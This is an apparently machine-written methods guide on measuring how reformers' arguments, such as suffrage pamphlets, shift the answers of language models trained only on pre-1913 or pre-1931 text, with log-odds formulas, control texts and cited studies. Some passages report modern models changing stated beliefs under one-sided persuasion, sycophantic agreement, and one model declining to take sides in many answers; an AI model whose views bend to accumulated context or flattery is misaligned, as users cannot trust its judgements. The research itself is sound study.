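# How to present reform arguments to language models trained on historical text

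## What period models are and how a reform-argument test works

A period model is a language model whose makers tried to train it only on text from before a chosen cutoff date, such as 1913 or 1930, so it tends to carry the knowledge and moral views of its time. A reform-argument test measures how far reformers' arguments move such a model. For example, a researcher asks a model with a 1913 cutoff whether women should have the vote and records how often the answer is yes, which gives the baseline. The researcher then asks the same question again, this time preceded by a suffrage pamphlet from the period, and measures the change from the baseline, which is called the update.

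A language model "reads" the pamphlet in a narrower sense than a person does. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts these numbers over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) until the predictions fit the text. The parameters are then fixed, and the pamphlet does not change them. It is part of the context, the text given to the model during the test, and affects the answer only while it is there. A fresh context contains neither the pamphlet nor the earlier question, so the model's answers return to the baseline. A researcher can therefore run the same test a thousand times and change one sentence, without earlier readings affecting the results as they could with a person.

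### Why the cutoff has to be real

*Vintage Large Language Models*, by Owain Evans, proposed building models of this kind with cutoffs as recent as 2019 or as early as 200 AD. Evans thought leakage, meaning later knowledge that gets in despite the cutoff, could be very low but never zero. Some of it comes from wrong dates in catalogues or modern footnotes in old books. Evans also describes a "shadow of the future" on old records, which is harder to remove. What people keep depends on what they care about, so libraries presumably had more reason to keep suffrage pamphlets once the suffragists had won.

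Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that telling a current chatbot the year is 1913 cannot replace training a period model, though it would be much cheaper, because no prompt fully removes the hindsight that training has put into the parameters. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions fail especially when the later knowledge bears on a question only through cause and effect. For example, the question "should women vote?" mentions no event after 1913, but a century of women voting strongly influences how a modern model answers it.

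### The models that exist

The largest of the well-documented period models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The filter for anachronisms missed some later material, so when asked about 1936, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list New Deal laws. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues planned a much larger successor, at the level of GPT-3, for the summer of 2026, but in mid-September the project's page still listed the 13-billion-parameter model as their largest and the successor as forthcoming.

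Talkie comes in two versions, and the choice between them matters for a moral test. The base version only continues text, while the chat version answers questions. Levine and colleagues first trained the chat version on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, which carry little risk of adding modern views. They then had one modern Claude model grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in listicles after the process. If the chat version answers yes on suffrage, its answer may partly reflect views from 2026.

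TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and stricter tuning. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, about 98 percent of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. They tuned the chat versions only on answers whose words all appear in a pre-1913 source passage or on a short list of function words. Some later material still got into the training data, and they traced the model's knowledge of the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes of long-running serials that the catalogue had dated to the year the series began.

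To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several period models about 1,744 historical events. When answers had to include the right year, the models recalled at most 0.1 percent of the events from after their cutoffs. Without that requirement, the highest figure was 0.9 percent, for talkie's chat version. These low figures are weak evidence that leaks are rare, because talkie recalled only 34.5 percent of events from before its cutoff under the strict rule, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2 percent. A model that recalls so few of the events it should know could have absorbed a fair amount of later text without showing it. Luo and colleagues also warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked in a way their test would miss. Leaked values are the main concern for a reform-argument test, since they would raise the baseline before the researcher has shown the model anything.

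Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each, built by Göttlich and colleagues. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper mainly about period models for Polish, reports that they were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could therefore give the same suffrage pamphlet to versions from before and after women gained the vote. The earliest version predates both the 1918 reform that gave some British women the vote and the 1920 suffrage amendment to the United States constitution, while the latest has a cutoff well after both. Göttlich and colleagues report that the models' answers reproduce period beliefs more reliably than prompting does. Luo and colleagues did not include Ranke-4B in their leak test.

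*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers 18 historical models, a small one (8 billion parameters) and a large one (70 billion) for each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each is a version of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, trained further on text from the century in question rather than trained from scratch on it. The 19th-century model may write in the style of its period, but there is no reason to think it has lost what Llama 3 learned about the 20th century. If a suffrage pamphlet changes this model's answer, the pamphlet may have persuaded it in some useful sense, or may only have brought back the answer Llama 3 already had, and the test cannot show which. The 70-billion-parameter versions are much larger than any of the models trained from scratch, which helps with long or difficult texts, but this ambiguity is a serious drawback.

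### How well such models represent their period

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Most of its 866 questions require an answer from a particular perspective within the period, such as that of an Indian physician and nationalist writing a history of education in 1922. They scored the models in two ways, which produced very different rankings.

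The first test measured the probability a model gives to the passage a period author wrote, compared with wrong or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie's base version ranked first of the seven models tested this way. On fill-in-the-gap questions, it favoured the authentic text 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times its size. In the second test, the models wrote their own answers. On the hardest writing tasks, talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and the best modern model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic period answers average 90.

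So talkie is better at recognising how people wrote in 1910 than at writing that way itself. A reform-argument test should therefore measure the update from the probabilities of short, fixed answers instead of grading essays. The base version also looks like the safer choice, since on knowledge and inference questions it scored 44.0 in the first kind of test, against 25.1 for the chat version. Even so, Underwood and colleagues think no model yet scores well enough to be a reliable basis for research that infers historical attitudes from probabilities, and none of the models they tested represents the period in a fully persuasive way. The modern ones caricature it, scattering "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and making women characters exaggeratedly pious. A modern model playing an opponent of suffrage would probably exaggerate in the same way.

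### Measuring the update

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers yes. The log-odds of yes are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the update is the log-odds after reading minus the log-odds before:

update = ln(*p*₁/(1−*p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1−*p*₀))

If the model favours women's suffrage 20 percent of the time at baseline and 30 percent after the pamphlet, the odds go from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43. The natural logarithms of these odds are about −1.39 and −0.85, so the update is about +0.54.

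Log-odds distinguish a move from 20 to 30 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7, from a move from 1 to 11 percent, which multiplies them by about 12. Percentage points are simpler, but they treat the two moves as equal. Log-odds are also convenient because they can be added. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on its strength, so independent pieces of evidence add to the log-odds. Two independent arguments that each add 0.54 would take the model from 20 percent to 30 and then to 42. If the second argument adds less than 0.54, subtraction gives the size of the shortfall.

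The log-odds measure exaggerates small changes in probability near zero. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent counts as 2.3, slightly more than a rise from 20 to 70 percent, though in the first case the model still almost never answers yes. It's best to print the raw probabilities next to the log-odds.

Asking a question only once is almost useless, because a model's answer is sampled from a distribution. When Yakura and colleagues prepared twelve moral questions for talkie, they drew 25 answers to each, and the answers to two of them (on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children) fell on both sides. With 20 answers before the pamphlet and 20 after, the standard error on the update in the example is about 0.74, which is larger than the update itself. With 400 before and 400 after, it falls to about 0.17. Researchers who have the model's weights can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no"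 directly instead of sampling.

That does not solve problems with wording. In the same preparation, talkie treated the phrase "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as referring to childbirth, so the researchers had to write "deliberately end". Another item, on married women working, was phrased so that the model continued with a verb instead of a judgement. A question can also get a yes because the model tends to agree with any statement it is given. The remedy is to ask each question in several forms, including some where yes is the conservative answer ("the vote should remain with men"), reverse the scores on those, and average the results. In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues similarly average the likelihood of a positive answer over various forms of each question.

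### What a valid test needs

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with period models. Their own experiment used a model as the stimulus to study people. They had 240 British and American participants talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its moral verdicts. Those who talked to talkie came away with a lower opinion of how much people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty. A reform-argument test instead studies the model, with a pamphlet as the stimulus, so the requirements carry over with some changes.

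*Historical grounding* is the material on which the model's picture of the period rests. A negative answer from TypewriterLM is evidence about what was printed, kept and scanned, mostly at Harvard, and not about what people thought in 1913. The researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack have found serious historical and methodological distortions in talkie, according to *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor. Outside checks help where they exist. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers with old Gallup polls and found that the majority side matched on five of eight questions, though the polls date from after talkie's cutoff. Suffrage allows a slightly better check, because several American states held referendums on it in 1912, though only men voted.

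*Temporal integrity* means keeping knowledge from after the cutoff date out of the whole set-up, not just the base model. Chat tuning can introduce later knowledge, and so can the context in a reform-argument test. For example, a pamphlet from a modern edition may include an editor's introduction that explains how the campaign ended. The question can also leak later ideas if it uses a phrase like "gender equality". The researcher has to probe the assembled set-up for these leaks, because asking the model whether it knows about later events doesn't reveal whether they are there.

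*Interaction specification* requires the researcher, before collecting results, to fix the pamphlet, the excerpt, the wordings and the number of draws, and to decide how to count an answer that takes no side. Otherwise, the researcher could too easily keep trying pamphlets until one works.

The last requirement, *comparative attribution*, concerns what the comparison holds constant. The reform-argument test has an advantage over the original experiment here, because it can compare the same model with and without the pamphlet. But a base model continues text in the manner in which it began, so after three pages of suffragist prose the most likely next sentence is a suffragist one, whether or not the reasoning was good. The researcher therefore needs two control texts from the period: one of equal length on a different subject, and one that states the suffragist position without giving reasons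 for it. If the pamphlet produces no bigger an update than the second control does, the update is imitation. To claim that a period model responds differently from a modern one, the researcher has to compare the two models, and Yakura and colleagues caution that no available pair differs only in its cutoff. The closest pair is talkie and the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues released with it, which has the same architecture but was trained on web text.

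### What evidence there is

No published experiment appears to compare ways of presenting reform arguments to a period model, though a few works come close. Qiu and colleagues include a task in which an AI system influences a historical model, and they track how that model's values change. But the influence comes from further training on the AI system's output, which changes the model's parameters, and no reformer's text is involved. Luo and colleagues suggest putting "future" events in a period model's context to see how it reacts, but leave that for later work. Yakura and colleagues imagine a game in which the player tries to change the past and can persuade its characters only with arguments that make sense in period terms. This game would be very nearly a reform-argument test, but nobody seems to have built it.

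Most of the evidence on how to present arguments comes from modern models or from people, and it may not transfer to period models. Modern models have learned from both the record of these debates and their outcome, and they already support suffrage so strongly that an argument has little room to move them further. Their makers have also trained them to be agreeable and careful. When Yakura and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 their moral questions, it declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, whereas talkie did not have to be pressed to take one. Period models are weaker too, and talkie has trouble staying coherent over long conversations, so a format that works on a large modern model may fail on talkie only because talkie cannot handle the text. People, unlike period models, remember last week's argument, care what their friends think, wonder who is funding a message and get tired of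 the subject. Results from either source can suggest which comparisons are worth running on a period model and perhaps the direction of an effect, but they are not a reliable guide to its size.

A researcher can present a set of reform arguments to a period model in four ways. In single exposure, the model reads one argument in a fresh context and then answers the test question. In cumulative exposure, the researcher adds the arguments to the same context one after another and repeats the question along the way. In paired exposure, each reform argument appears beside a counterargument taken from a text of the same period. In a staged debate, the two sides argue over several turns, and the model reads the debate, judges it or takes part in it.

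## Showing one argument at a time

Single exposure presents each argument in its own context. For example, the model might read a page about the taxes women pay before answering the question on suffrage, then start again in a new context with a page about women's factory work. The main advantage is that the researcher knows which text changed the answer. If the log-odds rise by 0.54 after the page on taxes, no earlier argument can have caused or weakened the rise.

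Comparing many arguments this way also takes little computation, since each new one adds only one condition to the test. Ranking fifty pamphlets takes fifty conditions and a baseline. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested arguments in sets instead. They collected 1,015 human-written arguments on 107 questions that divide Americans, and the full benchmark took 105,930 prompts per model. Showing each argument alone, with the same six wordings and 15 repeats, would have taken 100,980 prompts including the baselines. Testing in sets also makes it hard to trace an odd result to a particular argument. Arguments against banning TikTok moved one model, Llama 3.1 8B, 12.2 points towards a ban, and the result doesn't show which of them backfired.

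Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, showed four modern models one argument at a time. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz. After reading an argument, the models rated their agreement with the proposition from −2 (lowest) to 2 (highest). Over ten runs, Mistral's average rating went from −0.28 with no argument to 0.79 after a supporting one and −0.58 after an opposing one. Llama 3.2's average rose from −0.31 to 0.57 after a supporting argument, but it also rose to 0.07 after an opposing one. An opposing argument shouldn't increase agreement, so something besides the content was probably affecting the answers. Kaur didn't test unrelated text, which might have shown whether any added text would have the same effect.

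### One-sided arguments in a block or a dialogue

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, examined format more closely. The experiment used 30 questions on historical, political and religious topics, such as whether the Great Schism between the Eastern and Western churches was a good religious event, and 132 one-sided arguments, each one sentence long. Each of five models answered every question 50 times, and its majority answer counted as its view. The models ran at temperature zero, which makes them choose the most probable word each time, so the 50 responses were probably nearly identical. The results are therefore best read as shares of 30 questions, with each question worth 3.3 percentage points.

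The arguments appeared either as a plain paragraph (a block) or as a dialogue. In the dialogue, each argument was a question from the user, followed by an invented reply in which the model agreed. Some prompts asked for "yes" or "no" and others for "I agree" or "I disagree". The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model, when asked directly, gave the answer the arguments supported.

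| Model | Yes: baseline | Yes: block | Yes: dialogue | Agree: baseline | Agree: block | Agree: dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13 | 60 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 43 | 43 | 3 | 47 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 40 | 43 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The arguments raised agreement in every case, but in most cases the model still agreed with them on half of the questions or fewer. Cisneros-Velarde found no clear relationship between the number of arguments and their success.

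The format made a large but inconsistent difference. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that an impersonal yes/no question works best with an impersonal block, and a personal agree/disagree question with a dialogue. For each kind of question, this holds in only three of the five models. There may also be a confound. The printed example of the direct yes/no block states the conclusion ("the Great Schism was a good religious event") just before asking about it, while the agree/disagree version does not. This could be a mistake in the appendix, but if the real prompts did the same, some of the block's success came from that sentence.

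A badly worded prompt can hide the effect of an argument. When the prompt asked for confirmation ("Right? Answer only with a YES or NO"), all five models came out neutral on all 30 questions at baseline, and the arguments changed only one answer from one model. This is another reason to ask each question in several forms.

To check that the content mattered, Cisneros-Velarde gave each question another question's arguments. When both questions were in the same class (historical, political or religious), gpt-oss-120b's agreement in the dialogue format fell from 57 percent to 7, and Llama 3.3 70B's yes answers in the block format fell from 43 percent to 7. Most of the effect on these two models therefore came from the content. For Mistral and Gemma, the same swap made no difference to the direct agree/disagree results, which match the originals in every cell. Either the content of the arguments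 didn't affect these models' answers or the tables contain a copying error. With arguments from a different class, Mistral's agreement in the block format fell from 57 percent to 3, but Gemma's in the dialogue format fell only from 40 percent to 17. Gemma therefore still agreed with the viewpoint on five of the 30 questions after a series of irrelevant statements to which it had supposedly agreed.

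Cisneros-Velarde concludes that content explains the effect better than sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) does. That seems fair for gpt-oss-120b and the two Llamas, but less so for Gemma. For a period model, the block looks like the safer format, because the dialogue makes the model appear to have conceded each point already. The experiment shows that one-sided material shifts modern models' answers by an amount that depends on the format. It doesn't measure the shift from any single argument, because every question came with three to seven arguments at once.

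### Why the test needs a comparison text

Even with one argument per context, the update might not come from the argument. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 short stories and 30 pictures with no bearing on the study's moral questions. One story is about brushing out a beehive hairdo after a party, and another is about a drunk man who grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers placed the stories before the moral questions in prompts to four models.

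Some of the questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, Llama 3.2 3B gave the moral choice an average probability of 96.2 percent with no story, 75.7 percent after a neutral story, 74.7 percent after a pleasant one and 66.5 percent after an unpleasant one. The neutral stories lowered the average by about 2.1 in log-odds, roughly four times the update from the suffrage pamphlet in the earlier example. GPT-4.1 barely changed, going from 99.8 percent to 98.8 percent after an unpleasant story. When Qwen3-4B judged quarrels posted on Reddit, the probability that it cleared the person posting rose from 46.6 percent to 72.8 percent after a neutral story.

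Period models are closer in size to these small models than to GPT-4.1, so they may be as easy to disturb. But Shaw and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were not reliably harder to disturb. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help either.

An update measured from the bare baseline therefore mixes two effects, that of the argument and that of having any text there at all. The unrelated control text, or comparison text, separates them, because the researcher can subtract its effect:

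effect of the argument = log-odds after the argument − log-odds after the comparison text

For example, suppose the model says yes 20 percent of the time at baseline, 30 percent after the pamphlet and 27 percent after an equally long article on canal-building. The pamphlet's update is 0.54 in log-odds and the canal article's is 0.39, so only about 0.15 of the pamphlet's update can be attributed to its argument.

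The comparison text should be as long as the argument, because nobody knows how the disturbance grows with length. The stories averaged 941 characters, and a pamphlet can be many times longer. The comparison text should also have a similar mood, since unpleasant stories reduced moral choices more than neutral ones did. A grim account of sweated labour should be compared with something equally grim, perhaps a report of a shipwreck. Several comparison texts are better than one, in case a particular text happens to shift the answer.

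This matters most for updates of ordinary size. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that adding contextual details to a moral scenario mostly changed models' choices by 5 to 15 points, so a 10-point rise after a pamphlet is not unusual. Some of the rise could also be noise. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged the same dilemmas repeatedly, and their verdicts differed from their earlier ones 4 to 13 percent of the time.

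### When arguments work together

The main objection to showing one argument at a time is that arguments can depend on each other. Suppose argument A is that working women pay taxes and live under the factory laws, and argument B is that nobody should live under laws they have no say in. A lacks a principle that would make its facts matter, and many readers in 1913 would not have thought to apply B's principle to women. Together they make a direct case for giving women the vote, but a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that both are weak.

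Here is how that might look in an invented example:

| Context | Yes | Log-odds | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 20% | −1.39 | |
| A alone | 30% | −0.85 | +0.54 |
| B alone | 30% | −0.85 | +0.54 |
| A and B | 55% | +0.20 | +1.59 |

The two separate updates sum to about 1.08, which would bring the model to the 42 percent in the earlier example. When it sees both arguments together, the model reaches 55 percent, a joint update of about 1.59. The remaining 0.51 is the interaction between the arguments. Single exposure cannot detect this interaction because A and B never appear in the same context.

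The table is a small factorial design, which means a test of every combination of the arguments. It measures the interaction directly:

interaction = log-odds(A and B) − log-odds(A) − log-odds(B) + log-odds(neither)

With these numbers, that is 0.20 + 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.39 = 0.51. A positive result means the arguments reinforce each other, a negative result means they overlap, and zero means their effects add up. The same design works when B is a counterargument, as in paired exposure. Each cell still needs comparison text in place of any missing argument, or the cell with both arguments will also have the most text.

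The calculation has to use log-odds, because percentages can make two arguments appear to interact when they don't. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) explains that on a bounded scale, two effects that simply add will look mutually reinforcing below the midpoint and overlapping above it. For example, if the baseline is 5 percent and each argument alone raises it to 15, adding their effects in log-odds predicts 37 percent for both together, a rise of 32 points rather than 20, even with no interaction. Baselines this low are likely when a period model answers questions about reforms its period mostly rejected.

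Interactions also need more data than single updates do, because the estimate combines noise from four cells instead of two. With 400 answers per cell, the standard error on the interaction in the example is about 0.22. With 20 answers it is about 1.0, twice the size of the interaction. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) shows that a small test can mislead. Its pilot found a large interaction between the quality of evidence and its independence, but a bigger test found no sign of it in any of the five models that gave usable estimates.

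### The cost of testing every combination

Every argument is either in the context or not, so each added argument doubles the number of combinations. Two arguments need 4 conditions, three need 8 and ten need 1,024. For ten arguments, single exposure needs only 11 conditions. At 400 answers per condition, the full design for ten arguments takes 409,600 answers to one question, almost four times as many as all of MillStone needed per model. Researchers who can read the probabilities directly avoid the repeated sampling, but they still have to fit ten pamphlets into one context, and small period models may not handle that much text.

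Whether it is worth showing arguments one at a time depends on how often arguments interact, and the evidence on that is indirect. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave nine models arithmetic problems together with messages proposing an answer. Two messages proposing the same answer moved the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects, with a shortfall of 39 to 71 percent of the first message's effect. But the messages gave no reasons, so the second was more like another vote than another argument.

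Student essays are closer to the case of pamphlets. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) measured how much the premises in such essays help a language model predict the wording of the claim they support. Two premises together helped more than the sum of their separate contributions in 32 percent of cases, and four premises did so in 24 percent. In the rest, the premises' contributions mostly overlapped. However, a premise can make a claim's wording easier to predict without making the claim more convincing.

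An element can also hurt on its own but help when combined with another. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, a defendant's emotion or remorse could backfire on its own, but the two together were associated with less severe judgements. The study's regression doesn't establish that the combination caused the leniency.

Overlap therefore looks more common than reinforcement, so adding up single updates will probably overstate the combined strength of a set of arguments more often than understate it. Reinforcement could still matter a lot for reform arguments, because reformers often wrote pamphlets to answer several objections at once.

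Testing ten arguments alone and in every pair takes 56 conditions including the baseline, compared with 11 for single exposure and 1,024 for every combination. It finds any interaction between two arguments, but not those that need three or more. A smaller check adds one condition to single exposure, in which the model sees all ten arguments in the same context. If the joint update is far from the sum of the ten separate ones, some of the arguments interact, and the researcher can then test pairs to find out which.

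## Adding arguments one after another

Giving a model ten arguments at once shows only their combined effect. With cumulative exposure, the researcher adds one argument at a time and repeats the question after each one to see when the answer changes.

Adding arguments one after another is also closer to how reformers persuaded people. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft had to argue that women were capable of reason and seemed otherwise only because of how they were brought up. A suffragist writing in 1912 could take much of that for granted and spend a whole pamphlet on New Zealand, where women had voted since 1893. A model that reads only the pamphlet misses the earlier arguments it relies on. Someone who had come to support suffrage by 1913 had probably met the case many times, in newspapers, at meetings and at home. If a test stops after one pamphlet and finds no change, that is weak evidence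 about whether the full case would have worked.

The method also needs no more measurements than single exposure does, and the curve can show an effect that depends on three or more arguments together. But one series tests only one order, and a different order might give a different answer.

### Reading the curve

The result is a curve of the model's stance against the number of texts it has read. Here is an invented example with five suffrage pamphlets:

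| Pamphlets read | Yes | Log-odds | Change at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 | |
| 1 | 30% | −0.85 | +0.54 |
| 2 | 38% | −0.49 | +0.36 |
| 3 | 41% | −0.36 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 42% | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 60% | +0.41 | +0.73 |

With 400 answers at each point, the standard error on a single step is about 0.14, so the third and fourth steps could both be zero. By the fourth pamphlet, the curve appears to have leveled off. The obvious explanation is that the later pamphlets repeat the earlier ones, or that arguments of this kind can't move the model any further.

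A plateau could also mean that the model has stopped following the text. Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's chat version seemed to struggle with the complexity of even fill-in-the-gap questions, and a model like that may understand little of a fourth pamphlet. A simple check is to ask at each step about a detail that appears only in the first pamphlet, such as the name of a town. If the model can no longer answer, the plateau is not evidence about the arguments.

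Single exposure can show whether the late jump at the fifth pamphlet depends on the earlier pamphlets. If the fifth pamphlet alone, in a fresh context, also produces an update of about 0.73, it is a strong pamphlet by itself. If it produces only 0.20, the other 0.53 depended on what the model had read before it, as we would expect if later reformers relied on earlier ones.

A reversal, where the curve falls after a new text, might mean that the text is bad or that it conflicts with the model's existing views, but there are more mundane causes to rule out first. Reformers often quoted their opponents at length before answering them, and a base model may continue in the opponents' voice. The software may also have dropped the earliest pamphlet to make room for the latest one.

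### How modern models change as they read and argue

The most direct evidence on accumulation comes from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with text, and then asked the question again. They counted how often the model switched sides on a two-way choice. They also took ratings from 0 to 100 and measured behaviour, for example by letting the model approve or deny an application at an imaginary border post.

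The second stage took four forms:

- In *debate*, two models from different companies started on opposite sides and each tried to convince the other.
- In *persuasion*, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds, using one of five techniques: information, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people.
- In *reading*, the model read a political book or speech, cut off at 80,000 words, and summarised the parts that captured its spirit.
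- In *research*, the model searched the web for material about the same work and wrote up what it found.

The debate and persuasion tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer, with three runs of each. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions and 14 works, half of them conservative (such as Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*) and half progressive (such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*). The table shows the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the information technique.

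| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

(GPT-5's 13.5 for reading doesn't match the results for the individual works, which average 10.4.)

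The experiment gives no general reason to think that one-sided persuasion moves a model further than debate. Debate changed more of DeepSeek's answers than any of the five persuasion techniques did. For GPT-OSS, debate matched the best technique, and for Claude it beat three of the five. One-sided persuasion changed many more of GPT-5's answers than debate did, but on the 0-to-100 scale the model's rating moved almost equally, by 29.2 points after debate and 29.4 after informational persuasion.

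The debate and persuasion figures are also somewhat weaker evidence about moral argument than they appear. Half the items were requests, where a "changed belief" may mean only that one model convinced another to refuse. Geng and colleagues also picked items on which the models disagreed. Some of those disagreements probably arose by chance, and a model whose first answer was unusual for it would tend to switch back without any persuasion.

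The reading condition is the most similar to giving a model a stack of pamphlets. In that condition, conservative works changed an average of 27 percent of Claude's answers, while progressive works changed only 9 percent. Geng and colleagues think this is because the models started out leaning progressive and so had more room to move the other way. A period model reading suffrage pamphlets is probably in the same position as Claude reading conservative works, since the text argues against its starting view.

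The effect of length also differed between conservative and progressive books. Geng and colleagues tested readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two books of each kind. With the conservative books, longer readings generally changed more answers, and the number was still rising at 80,000 tokens. With the progressive books, the change came early or not at all. They had chosen four books that produced visible changes, so the results describe the effect of length when reading works and can't show how often it works.

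Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. A researcher who stops once the yes/no answer settles could miss later changes in how the model applies its view, for example when it decides whether to admit a woman to the electoral roll.

### Asking the same question again

To draw the curve, the researcher has to ask the same question after each pamphlet, which can be done in two ways. The simpler way is to ask in the same thread. The model reads a pamphlet, answers, reads the next pamphlet and answers again, with its earlier answers still in the context. The other way is to copy the context after each pamphlet, ask the question in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The original context then continues to the next pamphlet without the question or answer in it.

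Earlier answers could affect later ones. If the context already contains "No" four times after the same question, a base model becomes more likely to answer "No" a fifth time, regardless of the arguments in the pamphlets. A chat model might instead switch its answer, treating the repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong.

Survey researchers have the same worry about people. McDonald and Hanmer (2025), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested two predictions about asking the same respondents more than once. The "opinion anchor" hypothesis is that people want to look consistent, so repeated questions shrink the measured effect of an argument. The "opportunity to revise" hypothesis is that a second question gives people a chance to update, so the measured effect grows. Their two survey experiments supported the "opportunity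 to revise" hypothesis.

Other survey work is generally reassuring about the method. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking repeatedly made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. A later partial replication with 13,163 American adults, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, also favours repeated measures for most uses. These results don't settle the matter for models, because a model's habit of continuing patterns may be stronger or weaker than a person's wish to seem consistent.

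Copying the context before each question should be the default, since this is easy with a model, though impossible with a person. Running the same series again in a single thread, where the model's earlier answers stay in the context, then shows how much those answers matter. If the model says yes 60 percent of the time in the copies after five pamphlets, but 45 percent of the time in the single thread, the earlier answers lowered the log-odds of a yes by about 0.61.

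### New reasons or just more text

If a model's agreement rises as arguments are added, the model may be responding to the amount of suffragist prose or to repetition of one good argument, rather than to each new reason. Cisneros-Velarde found no clear relationship between the number of arguments and their success, which suggests that adding arguments may not increase persuasion.

Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a book change a model's answers. For each of ten political questions, they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to the question. The three conservative works they tested changed 90 percent of Grok's answers when it read them whole, and still changed 90 percent with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than specific information about the question.

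That seems only partly right about Grok. With only the ten most relevant sentences, 76.7 percent of Grok's answers changed, and with fifty the figure was back to 90 percent. Either the relevant passages or the rest of the book was enough alone. DeepSeek, which moved much less, went from 16.7 percent to 6.7 percent when the 200 sentences were missing. The results for different books also count against volume as the whole explanation. *Mandate for Leadership*, a recent set of policy proposals, changed 31.4 percent of GPT-5's answers, while Burke's *Reflections* changed 2.0 percent, though both are long conservative books.

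For a reform-argument test, the remedy is to run three series of equal length side by side. The first adds a new argument at each step. The second begins with the same pamphlet but then adds paraphrases of it instead of new arguments. The third adds unrelated text from the period. Suppose that after five texts the model says yes 60 percent of the time in the first series, 45 percent in the second and 27 percent in the third, from a baseline of 20 percent:

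| Comparison | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text against baseline | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases against unrelated text | 0.79 |
| New arguments against paraphrases | 0.61 |

The total rise is 1.79, but only 0.61 of it comes from the four new arguments. The 0.79 combines the effects of the first argument and its repetition. To separate them, the researcher can show the first pamphlet once and fill the remaining space with unrelated text.

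If a modern model writes the paraphrases, it may bring in modern phrasing and reasons. Paraphrases from period sources are better where they exist, and for suffrage they should be easy to find, because campaigners repeated the same points in leaflets and letters to newspapers.

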